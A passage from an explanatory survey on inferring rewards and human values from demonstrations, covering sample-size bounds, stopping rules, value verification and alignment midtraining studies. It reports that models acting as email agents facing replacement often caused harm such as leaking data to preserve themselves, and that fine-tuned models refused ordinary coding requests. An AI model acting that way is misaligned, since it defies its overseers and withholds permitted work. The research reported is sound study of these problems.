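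They also prove that tiny changes in the expert's observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward, but acting on the reversed reward can lose very little. At β = 1, an expert who prefers left by 0.01 goes left 50.25% of the time, and one with the opposite preference does so 49.75% of the time. Confusing the two gives the maximum distance of 1, but choosing the wrong side loses only 0.01.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too can construct a small bias that causes a very large error, but it has to distort the expert's choices at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they prove that

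expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the expert and the model

where c measures how sharply the likelihood curves. Halving the model's error therefore halves the bound. The number of demonstrations does not appear in it, so only a better model of the expert can lower it. Small model errors also caused only small reward errors in their tests, which included demonstrations by real people. But the proof assumes that the data identify a single reward, and Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem in which the smoothness condition fails.

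### Combining demonstrators who all make mistakes

A learner can also avoid modelling the mistakes. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, published in May 2026, each demonstrator comes with a declared limit on how much reward their behaviour loses. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

The woman loses 0.85 per walk on average. If her limit equals that loss, the learner keeps every value of the park from 0 to 6.8. Suppose a neighbour with the same preferences goes through the park on only 10% of walks and has a limit of 0.1. The neighbour's walks are compatible with values from 0 to 1.1, so the learner keeps only that range when it combines the two sets of walks. The range includes the true value and excludes the false estimate of 2.8.

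The central assumption is that no declared limit excludes the true reward. If that holds, the true reward stays in the set however many demonstrators the learner adds. But if someone had put the woman's limit at 0.5, the learner would keep only values from 0.41 to 1.1, which exclude the true reward. It would have no sign of the error, because the two ranges still overlap.

The paper gives two guarantees on how badly the best policy could do under any reward left in the set. The first applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their limits are small. The second requires demonstrators varied enough that every seriously wrong reward would put at least one of them over the limit, and the limits that rule out these rewards must be nearly exact. It can hold even if no demonstrator is close to optimal. Both guarantees assume that the learner knows each demonstrator's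 behaviour exactly, so they don't establish how many trajectories it needs.

In one experiment, which resembles the habit example, each demonstrator on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals knew how to use one portal and planned as if the other 19 did not exist. The table shows how far the best policy fell short under the learned reward, with 100 trajectories per demonstrator.

| Method | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
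|---|---|---|
| Declared limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Standard noise model | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The standard model barely improved with 20 times as much data, because for each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators behaved as if it didn't exist. In a test with a language model, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools. The reward learned from declared limits scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the standard model.

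Reliable limits may be hard to obtain. The paper suggests starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but the guarantees do not cover limits chosen this way. An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), required an optimal expert in addition to the sub-optimal ones. It found that adding experts of known quality can greatly narrow the set of compatible rewards but makes that set statistically harder to estimate.

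### Offering more than one answer

A learner needs to know even less about the demonstrator if it may give several answers and only the best one counts. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (Chakraborty and Ma, September 2026) analyses this for single questions, each answered once by the demonstrator. The learner has a list of N possible rewards, all between 0 and 1, and sees the demonstrator's answers but not how good they were. It aims to do at most ε worse than the demonstrator, who may be arbitrarily bad.

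Suppose a question has two possible answers and the demonstrator gives the right one 52% of the time. A learner that may give only one answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the right one with 95% confidence. If the learner may give two answers, it can give both and always be right, so it doesn't have to measure the demonstrator's slight bias towards the right answer.

With one answer, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows like 1/ε². With k answers, where k is at least two, Chakraborty and Ma prove that with probability 1 − δ it is enough to have

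(3 ln N/ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1)/ε

demonstrations. For 1,000 possible rewards, an error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 4,000 with two answers and 1,900 with ten. The corresponding figure for one answer is about 99,000, ignoring constants. They also prove that no method can improve on these growth rates in general.

Their algorithm gives each possible reward a weight and picks answers that together satisfy rewards with as much of the total weight as possible. If the demonstrator's answer scores well under a reward that the learner's answers neglected, that reward's weight rises. If the learner did better than the demonstrator under a reward, its weight falls, but never to zero, so one bad demonstration can't eliminate the true reward.

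The guarantee can also cover every reward on the list at once, which is useful when nobody knows which one will matter. The count still grows like 1/ε, but in the example it rises to about 6,100 with two answers and about 4,000 with ten. When the permitted error is small compared with 1/k, answers beyond the second no longer improve the growth rate.

These guarantees hold for a demonstrator with an unknown bias because they don't require the learner to recover the reward. A navigation app that always offers the woman both routes can do at least as well as her habit without learning whether she likes the park. But someone still has to choose between the routes, and if she chooses out of habit, she will keep walking through the park. Chakraborty and Ma count the best answer as if the choice were always perfect, and leave open how much worse the result would be if it weren't.

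## Checking whether there are enough demonstrations

The formulas for the number of demonstrations depend on quantities that a planner rarely knows in advance, such as how often the rarest important situation arises. It is easier to collect demonstrations one at a time and check after each whether the learner can stop. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gave the first practical basis for such a check. The check uses plausible loss, which active learners also use to choose questions, but averages it over all starting states.

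### Stopping when a high percentile of the loss is small

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a stopping rule.

1. After each demonstration, update the posterior over rewards and find the best policy for the most probable reward.
2. Draw a sample of rewards from the posterior.
3. For each sampled reward R, calculate how much the current policy would lose compared with the best policy for R.
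4. Sort the losses and find a high percentile, usually the 95th, with an allowance for sampling error.
5. Stop if this percentile is below the tolerance. Otherwise, ask for another demonstration.

Doubling every reward also doubles the policy loss, so a tolerance in raw reward is hard to interpret. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = (V\* − V(π)) / (V\* − V(random))

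where V\* is the value of the best policy under the sampled reward. A tolerance of 0.1 then means losing a tenth of what random behaviour would lose.

We can apply the rule to the six-cell grid, using raw reward for simplicity. Suppose the learner gives "costly grey" and "colour-blind" even odds, assumes β = 1 and sees one trajectory from the top right. Its belief in costly grey rises to 88%, so it plans the detour. If the expert were colour-blind, the detour would lose 1.39 from the top right, or 0.28 on average over the five starts. The chance of this is still 12%, so the 95th percentile of the loss is 0.28, and a learner with a tolerance of 0.1 asks for more demonstrations. A second such trajectory raises the belief to 98%, so the 95th percentile falls to zero and the learner can stop.

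### How many posterior samples to draw

When the weights vary continuously, the learner has to estimate the percentile from samples. Suppose it draws 59 independent samples from the posterior and all the losses fall below the tolerance. If the posterior's 95th percentile were above the tolerance, each sample would have less than a 95% chance of falling below it, and the chance of all 59 doing so would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.05. The learner can therefore be about 95% confident that the percentile is below the tolerance. The same confidence about the 99th percentile requires 299 samples.

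With 59 samples, the learner will often request demonstrations it doesn't need. After two trajectories on the grid, each sample has a 1.8% chance of being the colour-blind reward, so all 59 losses fall within the tolerance only about one time in three. With 1,000 samples, Brown and Niekum's formula allows 39 losses above the tolerance, and only about 18 would exceed it, so the learner would almost certainly stop requesting demonstrations.

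Drawing more samples takes computing time rather than the expert's time, but it only makes the estimate of the percentile more precise. Lowering the percentile itself usually takes more demonstrations. The samples come from a random walk through the space of rewards, where neighbouring steps are similar, so 59 consecutive steps provide much less information than 59 independent draws.

### How well the rule works

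Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9×9 grids with eight kinds of terrain. They scaled the rewards so that no policy could lose more than 10. The bound on the 95th percentile averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine, and it was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of trials. Syed and Schapire's formula gave a bound of 48 after nine demonstrations, well above the maximum possible loss, and the formula would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. However, the nine demonstrations covered all nine possible starts, and random starts would probably have required more demonstrations to reach the same bounds.

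The bound applies to any policy, including one the learner didn't derive from the demonstrations. Given one demonstration of safe driving, it correctly ranked a safe policy above one that ignored other cars, and ranked a policy that tried to hit them below both. A bound that only compared feature totals ranked the safe policy last. The safe policy kept to the right while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, and this difference outweighed the collisions.

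Trinh and colleagues tested the stopping rule with simulated experts on grids, a driving task, a moon-landing game and a task where a robot must avoid lava. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls if the learner stops too early or too late. On the grids and the driving task, the score was close to its maximum of 1 for every tolerance from 0.1 to 0.5.

The savings were smaller than the comparison with worst-case formulas suggests. One variant of the rule stops once the learner has improved enough on an existing policy. Under this variant, the simulated expert had to show the right action in about two thirds of all states on the grids and the driving task. Trinh and colleagues report similar numbers for the main rule. Letting the learner choose the states reduced the number of demonstrations needed by about 13%.

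They also asked 11 people to teach a simulated agent, without telling them which stopping rule was in use.

| Stopping rule | States shown, grid | Rating out of 5, grid | States shown, driving | Rating out of 5, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile of policy loss | 22% | 4.3 | 25% | 4.2 |
| Policy unchanged for three demonstrations | 45% | 3.5 | 69% | 3.0 |
| Correct on held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.0 | 60% | 4.0 |

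The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated experts at the same tolerance, even though 14% of people's demonstrations on the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. Perhaps people needed fewer because they chose informative states instead of random ones.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later made the same kind of criterion the target for a learner that chooses its own queries. If the aim is to know the reward and not just to act well, the learner should instead measure the remaining uncertainty about the reward weights.

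### Checks that do not rely on the posterior

The simplest alternative is to stop when the policy stops changing. This prevents the learner from stopping while its policy is still changing, but the policy may be stable only because recent demonstrations were redundant. On the six-cell grid, a learner with weights of (−1, −2) keeps the same policy however many error-free trajectories it receives from cells other than the top right. If it stops after three demonstrations without a change, it has a 51% chance of stopping before it receives one from the top right, the only start that would correct it. In Trinh and colleagues' simulations, this rule was much less accurate than the percentile rule, although it needed somewhat fewer demonstrations on the grids and the driving task.

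Held-out demonstrations can show that a learner predicts the expert badly, even if its posterior is concentrated on the wrong reward. The calculation for posterior samples applies here too, so 59 correct predictions in a row give 95% confidence that the learner errs less than 5% of the time. But 59 demonstrations take the expert's time and may still miss a rare situation. On the grid, five random trajectories have a 33% chance of all missing the top-right start. A noisy expert at β = 1 takes the best action from the top right only 42% of the time, so it is better to measure the probability the learner gave to the expert's actions than to require an exact match.

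Tests in changed environments catch rewards that work only under the original dynamics. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions (2020)* gives an example of two rewards on a 3×3 grid that have the same best policy if every move succeeds. If the agent can slip, the best policies differ, because one of the rewards makes it worth accepting a penalty of 1 to keep away from a cliff with a penalty of 4.

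Training a new policy from scratch can expose a faulty reward even in the original environment. In the same paper's maze experiment, one algorithm learned a reward and a policy together. That policy scored −5.4, close to the −5.2 of a policy trained on the true reward. A new policy trained on the learned reward scored −27.3 in the same maze and −22.7 after the wall moved. The learned reward was apparently adequate only for the situations that the first policy visited.

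Training a new policy on the learned reward can miss faults too. In a small environment in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions (2023)*, longer training eventually moved the learned reward further from the true one, but newly trained policies did no worse. These experiments also used the true reward to score policies. When the true reward is unknown, a person has to judge the behaviour or give new demonstrations in the changed environment.

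### A short test of an agent's values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) design a test for an agent that has finished learning. The agent passes if its policy loses at most ε in value under the human's reward, whichever state it starts from. The tester does not need to find out the agent's exact reward, so the test can be much shorter than the learning process.

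If the agent plans perfectly and its reward uses the same features as the human's, two questions are enough on the six-cell grid:

- From the top right, does the agent prefer the detour to the direct route?
- From the bottom left, does it prefer ending the episode to bumping into a wall first?

An agent with weights (−1, −2) fails the first question, and one with weights (0, −1) fails the second because it is indifferent. Any weights that pass both lie strictly inside the wedge of compatible rewards, so they produce the right policy.

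This test detects wrong priorities regardless of how the agent acquired them. The result is less certain if the agent can only show which action it takes, because an agent that sometimes acts at random could choose correctly during the test and wrongly later. In a simulated driving task, Brown and colleagues condensed 100 preferences from a simulated person into six questions that classified every test reward correctly. A pilot study with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy.

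They also prove that two specially designed environments are enough to verify an agent across every environment with the same states and reward. But the tester must know the true reward and see the agent's entire policy in both environments, and the proof again assumes that the agent plans perfectly.

### When the checks pass and the reward is wrong

The percentile rule is reliable only if the model behind the posterior is accurate. Suppose the expert on the six-cell grid has a temperature of 1, but the learner assumes 0.1. Starting from the top right, the expert moves left first 11% of the time. When that happens, the learner's odds for the colour-blind reward rise from even to about 500,000 to 1. All 59 samples would almost certainly agree, and the learner would stop with a policy that walks through the grey cell. With the correct temperature, the odds would be only 4 to 1, and the learner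 would ask for more demonstrations.

Brown and Niekum found the same problem when 20% of the expert's moves were random. When the learner assumed a temperature of 0.02, its bound was often below the true loss. Assuming temperatures of about 0.1 to 1 gave accurate bounds.

Held-out moves can reveal this kind of error. If the expert on the grid moves down first, the learner that assumes 0.1 becomes almost certain of the right reward, but the geometric mean probability it gives to held-out moves from the top right falls from 3.5% to 1.4%. Random guessing would give 25%. When the posterior narrows but held-out predictions get worse, the planner should suspect that the model of the demonstrator is wrong, even if the inferred reward looks plausible.

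A narrowing posterior does not by itself show that there are enough demonstrations. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) infers a language model's reward in five rounds, from pairs that each contain one of its outputs and one of a baseline model's. The paper treats a widening posterior as a sign of conflicting data or a wrong model. But with the Gaussian posterior and the likelihood it uses, a correctly fitted posterior can never widen between rounds, even if the new pairs contradict the old ones. Training a model on the inferred reward is a more informative test. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic words by producing incoherent text, while rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward.

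Testing predictions on held-out walks does not expose every error. The woman who walks through the park out of habit does so on 85% of her walks. A learner that ignores the habit infers that she values the park at 2.8 and predicts exactly 85%. Its policy is therefore stable, its posterior narrows, and its held-out predictions are as good as they can be. The learner would also pass a test of values based on her walks, because the test would contain the same error.

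New demonstrations in a changed environment could reveal the problem. If she kept her habit after moving to a house where the park route took 12 extra minutes, the learner would predict that she'd go through the park on 59% of walks, but she would do so on 82%. Fitting the new walks separately would put the park's value at 3.9. Estimates that differ this much between environments suggest that the model is missing something. A planner who looked only at the second estimate might conclude that she liked the park even more than expected.

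Missing features can produce another warning sign. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm infer the demonstrator's temperature together with the weights. The robot's model had three features for moving a cup: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When a simulated demonstration kept the cup near the table, the robot inferred the right weights and a low temperature. When the demonstration kept the cup away from a person's body, no weights fitted well, and the posterior spread almost evenly over all of them at the highest temperatures available.

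A high temperature under every reward could therefore prompt the robot to stop and ask for clarification. But the robot can't tell from this alone whether a feature is missing or its model of the person is wrong, and it may mistake either for ordinary noise. Adding features also makes it easier for some combination to fit a demonstration that the person gave for another reason. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot with many features would need much more human input, and more varied input, before it could detect that none of its rewards explained everything it had seen.

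## Learning human values from a few examples

There are far more possible sets of human values than possible rewards for the colours on a grid. The number of possibilities determines the minimum number of demonstrations a learner needs, however good the teacher is.

### A minimum set by counting

Suppose there are M possible rewards, and the learner can distinguish K kinds of demonstration. A sequence of n demonstrations can then take Kⁿ different forms. The learner infers one reward from each form, so it can single out every reward only if Kⁿ is at least M. That means

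n ≥ log M / log K

The coloured-tile experiment had eight possible rewards, and people could cross the tiles in many more than eight ways, so one trajectory may be enough to identify the reward. With a million possible rewards and only two kinds of demonstration, such as a left turn or a right turn, the minimum is 20 demonstrations, because 19 can distinguish at most 524,288 rewards and 20 can distinguish up to 1,048,576. *FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reasoning for yes/no preferences, where N answers can distinguish at most 2ᴺ people. Its largest experiment had 1,500 simulated users, so telling them all apart would take at least 11 answers.

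A teacher and learner must agree on a code in advance to be sure of reaching this minimum. Goldman and Kearns rule out such codes, and without one the number of examples needed can be much higher. In the earlier case with 1,000 objects, the counting minimum is one labelled example, but teaching the rule that has no exceptions requires labelling all 1,000 objects.

Repetition also wastes demonstrations. A learner that multiplies likelihoods ignores the order of the demonstrations, so 20 walks past the same junction give it only a count of left turns, from 0 to 20. This count can distinguish at most 21 rewards, whereas walks past 20 different junctions could distinguish a million. Errors also raise the minimum number of demonstrations needed. If each yes/no answer is wrong 10% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits instead of one, and distinguishing a million rewards takes about 38 answers.

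### How a prior changes the number

The counting bound treats all rewards alike, but a learner that starts with a higher probability on the right reward needs fewer demonstrations. Suppose each demonstration doubles the odds of the right reward against all the others combined, and the learner stops once it gives that reward a probability of 95%.

| Prior probability of the right reward | Demonstrations needed |
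|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 8 |
| One in a million | 25 |
| One in a billion | 35 |
| Zero | No number is enough |

A prior that reduces the number of demonstrations needed for some people increases it for others. Suppose 90% of people share one reward, and the other 10% are spread evenly over 999,999 alternatives. The teacher and learner could agree that a left turn means the common reward, and that a right turn means 20 more turns will follow to identify one of the others. The common reward then takes one demonstration and every other reward takes 21, for an average of three. Allowing three demonstrations per person would fail to identify the reward of one person in ten.

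Social norms involve the same trade-off. In *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026) collected norms from 22 Arab countries on 200 aspects of behaviour, such as alcohol and business dress. If each aspect had two possible norms and any combination could occur, a learner would need 200 yes/no answers to learn one person's norms. If a person's country determined all 200, five answers would be enough, since they can distinguish up to 32 countries. But a learner that wrongly assumed this would misjudge everyone whose norms differ from their country's, and it might never discover the mistake from those five answers.

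### What values lack that grid tasks have

The six-cell grid came with a list of features, but there is no agreed list for values. Liang and colleagues sorted their 200 aspects into 16 categories and had people check them, but warn that the data may miss emotional expression and non-verbal communication. Methods that adapt language models to individuals often take their features from a neural network instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a common form, in which a person's reward is a weighted sum of shared scores for qualities such as conciseness or formality. Such a reward can't reflect someone's view on when to break a promise unless one of the scores happens to track it.

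People rarely make some of the most important choices. Few have had to decide whether to turn off a relative's life support, so random demonstrations will seldom include that choice. A teacher can't set up such a decision as easily as it can pick a new starting cell. The learner can ask about a hypothetical case, but it must then assume that people would do what they say.

A learner of human values also has to learn from many demonstrators who disagree. In Liang and colleagues' data, norms in Egypt and Syria discourage holding hands in public, while norms in Lebanon and Tunisian cities accept it. If a learner pooled demonstrations from these places and saw couples hold hands half the time, it would infer that people are indifferent to it, even though there may be nobody who is.

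A person's values may not be stable or consistent either. One of Singh and colleagues' simulated users could prefer a vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another, because the user's description did not mention diet. The researchers made the choices more consistent by having a language model add details to the descriptions. The average uncertainty of a choice fell from 0.64 to 0.13, on a scale where a coin toss scores 0.69. Researchers cannot do this with real people. If people's values change, their old demonstrations are evidence about a reward they no longer have. Liang and colleagues plan to track such changes but have not yet done so.

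### Copying a person's style

A pretrained language model gives most strings of words a very low probability, so it can act as a strong prior over what a person might write. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) used seven texts, such as emails or news articles, to adapt a model to their author. Their method, DITTO, first fine-tunes the model on these texts. The model then writes its own versions, and further training makes it favour the author's texts over its own versions, and its later versions over its earlier ones. This produces many comparisons from a few texts, but all the information about the author comes from the seven originals.

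When GPT-4 judged which outputs sounded more like each of 20 authors, DITTO beat other methods in 77% of comparisons on average. Fine-tuning on the same texts without DITTO's extra training comparisons won 65%. In a separate study, 16 people each supplied four emails and then judged outputs for two new email tasks without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Share of comparisons won |
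|---|---|
| GPT-4 without examples | 27.3% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the person's emails in the prompt | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the emails | 55.5% |
| DITTO | 68.8% |

Most of the benefit came from the first few texts. Compared with training on one text, the win rate was about 12% higher with three and 15% higher with seven.

Shaikh and colleagues also compared four emails with 500 yes/no preferences from the same person. Training on the preferences still did not match DITTO, which used the emails. The test covered only one person, but the counting bound suggests a reason for the result. A yes/no answer carries at most one bit, while a 100-word email could carry up to 100 bits if the writer chose each word from just two alternatives.

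The new emails were similar to the ones people had supplied, so this experiment tested style only in familiar cases. After training, the models also often refused to write programs, although nobody had demonstrated such refusals. Shaikh and colleagues solved this by switching off the added weights for other tasks.

Singh and colleagues build a prior for learning about people by training a model on more than a million preferences from simulated users. The model learns to infer a new user's tastes from a few labelled comparisons. When 50 real people each judged answers to 11 questions, they preferred the personalised answer to the original model's 68% of the time. With simulated users, the personalised model won 82.6% of comparisons with the original model. But a model given ordinary preference training won 72.4%, so much of the improvement apparently didn't depend on personal examples. The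 questions were mostly about harmless matters such as travel. Singh and colleagues left values out of their main experiments because of the risk of amplifying biases, though they ran a check on a dataset about values.

Good features can reduce the number of examples further. *FaST* (2025) learns one weight per feature for each user, and on one dataset it stayed accurate with 16 examples. A language model with the user's examples in its prompt predicted preferences little better than chance. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also estimates a few weights per person, but chooses each comparison based on what the learner is still unsure about. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) trains a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to infer a person's reward from examples in its prompt.

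### Identical demonstrations, different values

A learner can copy someone's writing style without knowing the reasons behind it, but it may need to know the reasons behind their choices to act on their values in a new situation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how much the reasons a learner infers can depend on its prior. They trained one copy of a language model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. Both copies then learned from identical demonstrations, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. More cheese demonstrations of this kind could not have shown which copy had learned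 the right values.

Li and colleagues also tested this kind of training, called midtraining, on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by causing harm, such as leaking company data. The documents explained why a model should not put its own survival first, and the demonstrations were simple conversations. Together they reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another, much more than either did alone. With the documents, 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations were needed for similar performance. However, the experiments still used 1,250 to 80,000 demonstrations and 41 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents.

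Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, examined what happens when a few demonstrations contradict the prior. They trained models on documents that taught one of two motives for choosing ships for trade routes, either maximising profit or following a charter of seven rules. The models then saw 8,192 demonstrations. In one version, every demonstration fitted both motives. In the other, 164 of them (2%) fitted only the motive that the documents had not taught. The table shows how often the models then followed the motive from the documents when the two conflicted.

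| Motive in the documents | All demonstrations fit both | 2% fit only the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

Baines and colleagues see this as a sign that midtraining is fragile. But the other 8,028 demonstrations fit both motives equally well, so the only relevant evidence is the 164 demonstrations that contradict the documents. A Bayesian learner might well revise its beliefs too. That is useful if the 164 demonstrations correct a bad prior, but harmful if they are mistakes.

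Their other main result is harder to explain away. When the demonstrations covered only five of the seven rules, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The improvement was smaller when the documents described those two rules without giving examples. Descriptions therefore helped in situations the demonstrations didn't cover, but not reliably.

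OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found even less transfer. Training a model on stories about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems affected its answers to similar stories, but didn't consistently change its behaviour in realistic conversations or agent tasks. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result, because OpenAI used stories where they used explanations, and followed them with training in reasoning where they used demonstrations of good behaviour. A follow-up to Li and colleagues' work, *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, reports that training Gemini 3 Flash on documents and conversations gave it traits that held in unfamiliar situations.

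### Inferring a language model's reward

Researchers can check inferred rewards more easily when the demonstrator is a language model whose training reward they know. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models to avoid toxic language, then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer the reward from the models' outputs. The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy.

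One run produced 60 candidate rewards, and eight of the accurate ones still gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues consider this variety useful because a designer can choose the reward that suits the task, but the designer needs other information to make that choice. *IR³* (2026) infers a reward by learning to pick out a tuned model's response from several by the untuned model. It also acknowledges that several rewards can explain the same behaviour.

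The choice of examples mattered here too. In a small experiment with 500 sentences, adding toxic examples to a fixed set of harmless ones raised precision from 64% to 74%, while adding harmless examples to a fixed set of toxic ones lowered precision.

Bou and colleagues also tried their Bayesian method on helpfulness, which is less clear-cut. The inferred reward picked the tuned model's response over the original model's about 73% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, and a model eight times larger hardly improved this. The method's uncertainty rose with distance from the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. This relationship is largely built into the method, because the uncertainty of a weighted sum grows as its features become more extreme. The uncertainty would not reveal that the inferred reward was missing a value in a situation that resembled the training data.

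### When a good prior is enough

These results suggest that a few well-chosen examples and a good prior are enough for many purposes. Someone who asks a model for an email can read the draft before sending it, so a mistake does little harm, and it doesn't matter whether the model has found the right reward. Pretraining can also supply knowledge that would take many demonstrations to teach. In Liang and colleagues' multiple-choice test of norms, the large model Qwen3.6-Plus answered 80.5% of the English questions correctly without any training on their data. A much smaller Qwen model scored 63.3% before training on tens of thousands of preference pairs and 68.6% afterward.

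The same results may also mean that most of what the models appear to learn comes from the prior, and that the prior's errors go undetected. Baines and colleagues' two charter-trained models discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, but one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 got the highest score for culturally appropriate English answers, 4.91 out of 5 as rated by another language model, but picked the wrong behaviour in a quarter of the English multiple-choice questions. Language models also did the judging in Shaikh and colleagues' test with 20 authors and simulated the users in Singh and colleagues' study, so an error that these models shared might not have lowered any of those scores. The studies with real people are better evidence, but they tested only emails and everyday questions.

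The decision depends on whether someone would notice a mistake before it did serious harm. People would usually catch mistakes in style or routine requests in time. They might not catch a mistake in a rare, high-stakes choice, and the experiments with undemonstrated rules give little reason to trust the prior in those cases.

A planner can look for such mistakes by training two models with different priors on the same demonstrations and finding questions they answer differently. For the cheese models, one such question would be whether to buy an expensive American car or a cheap import. The planner should then ask these questions of the person whose values the models are learning.

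Making the inferred reward readable can also help. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour and is written as code, which a person can inspect. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a person's inferred preferences in ordinary language and turns the person's feedback into a prior for the next estimate. The person can then correct a preference directly instead of demonstrating it many times, but only if the model has a feature that represents that preference.
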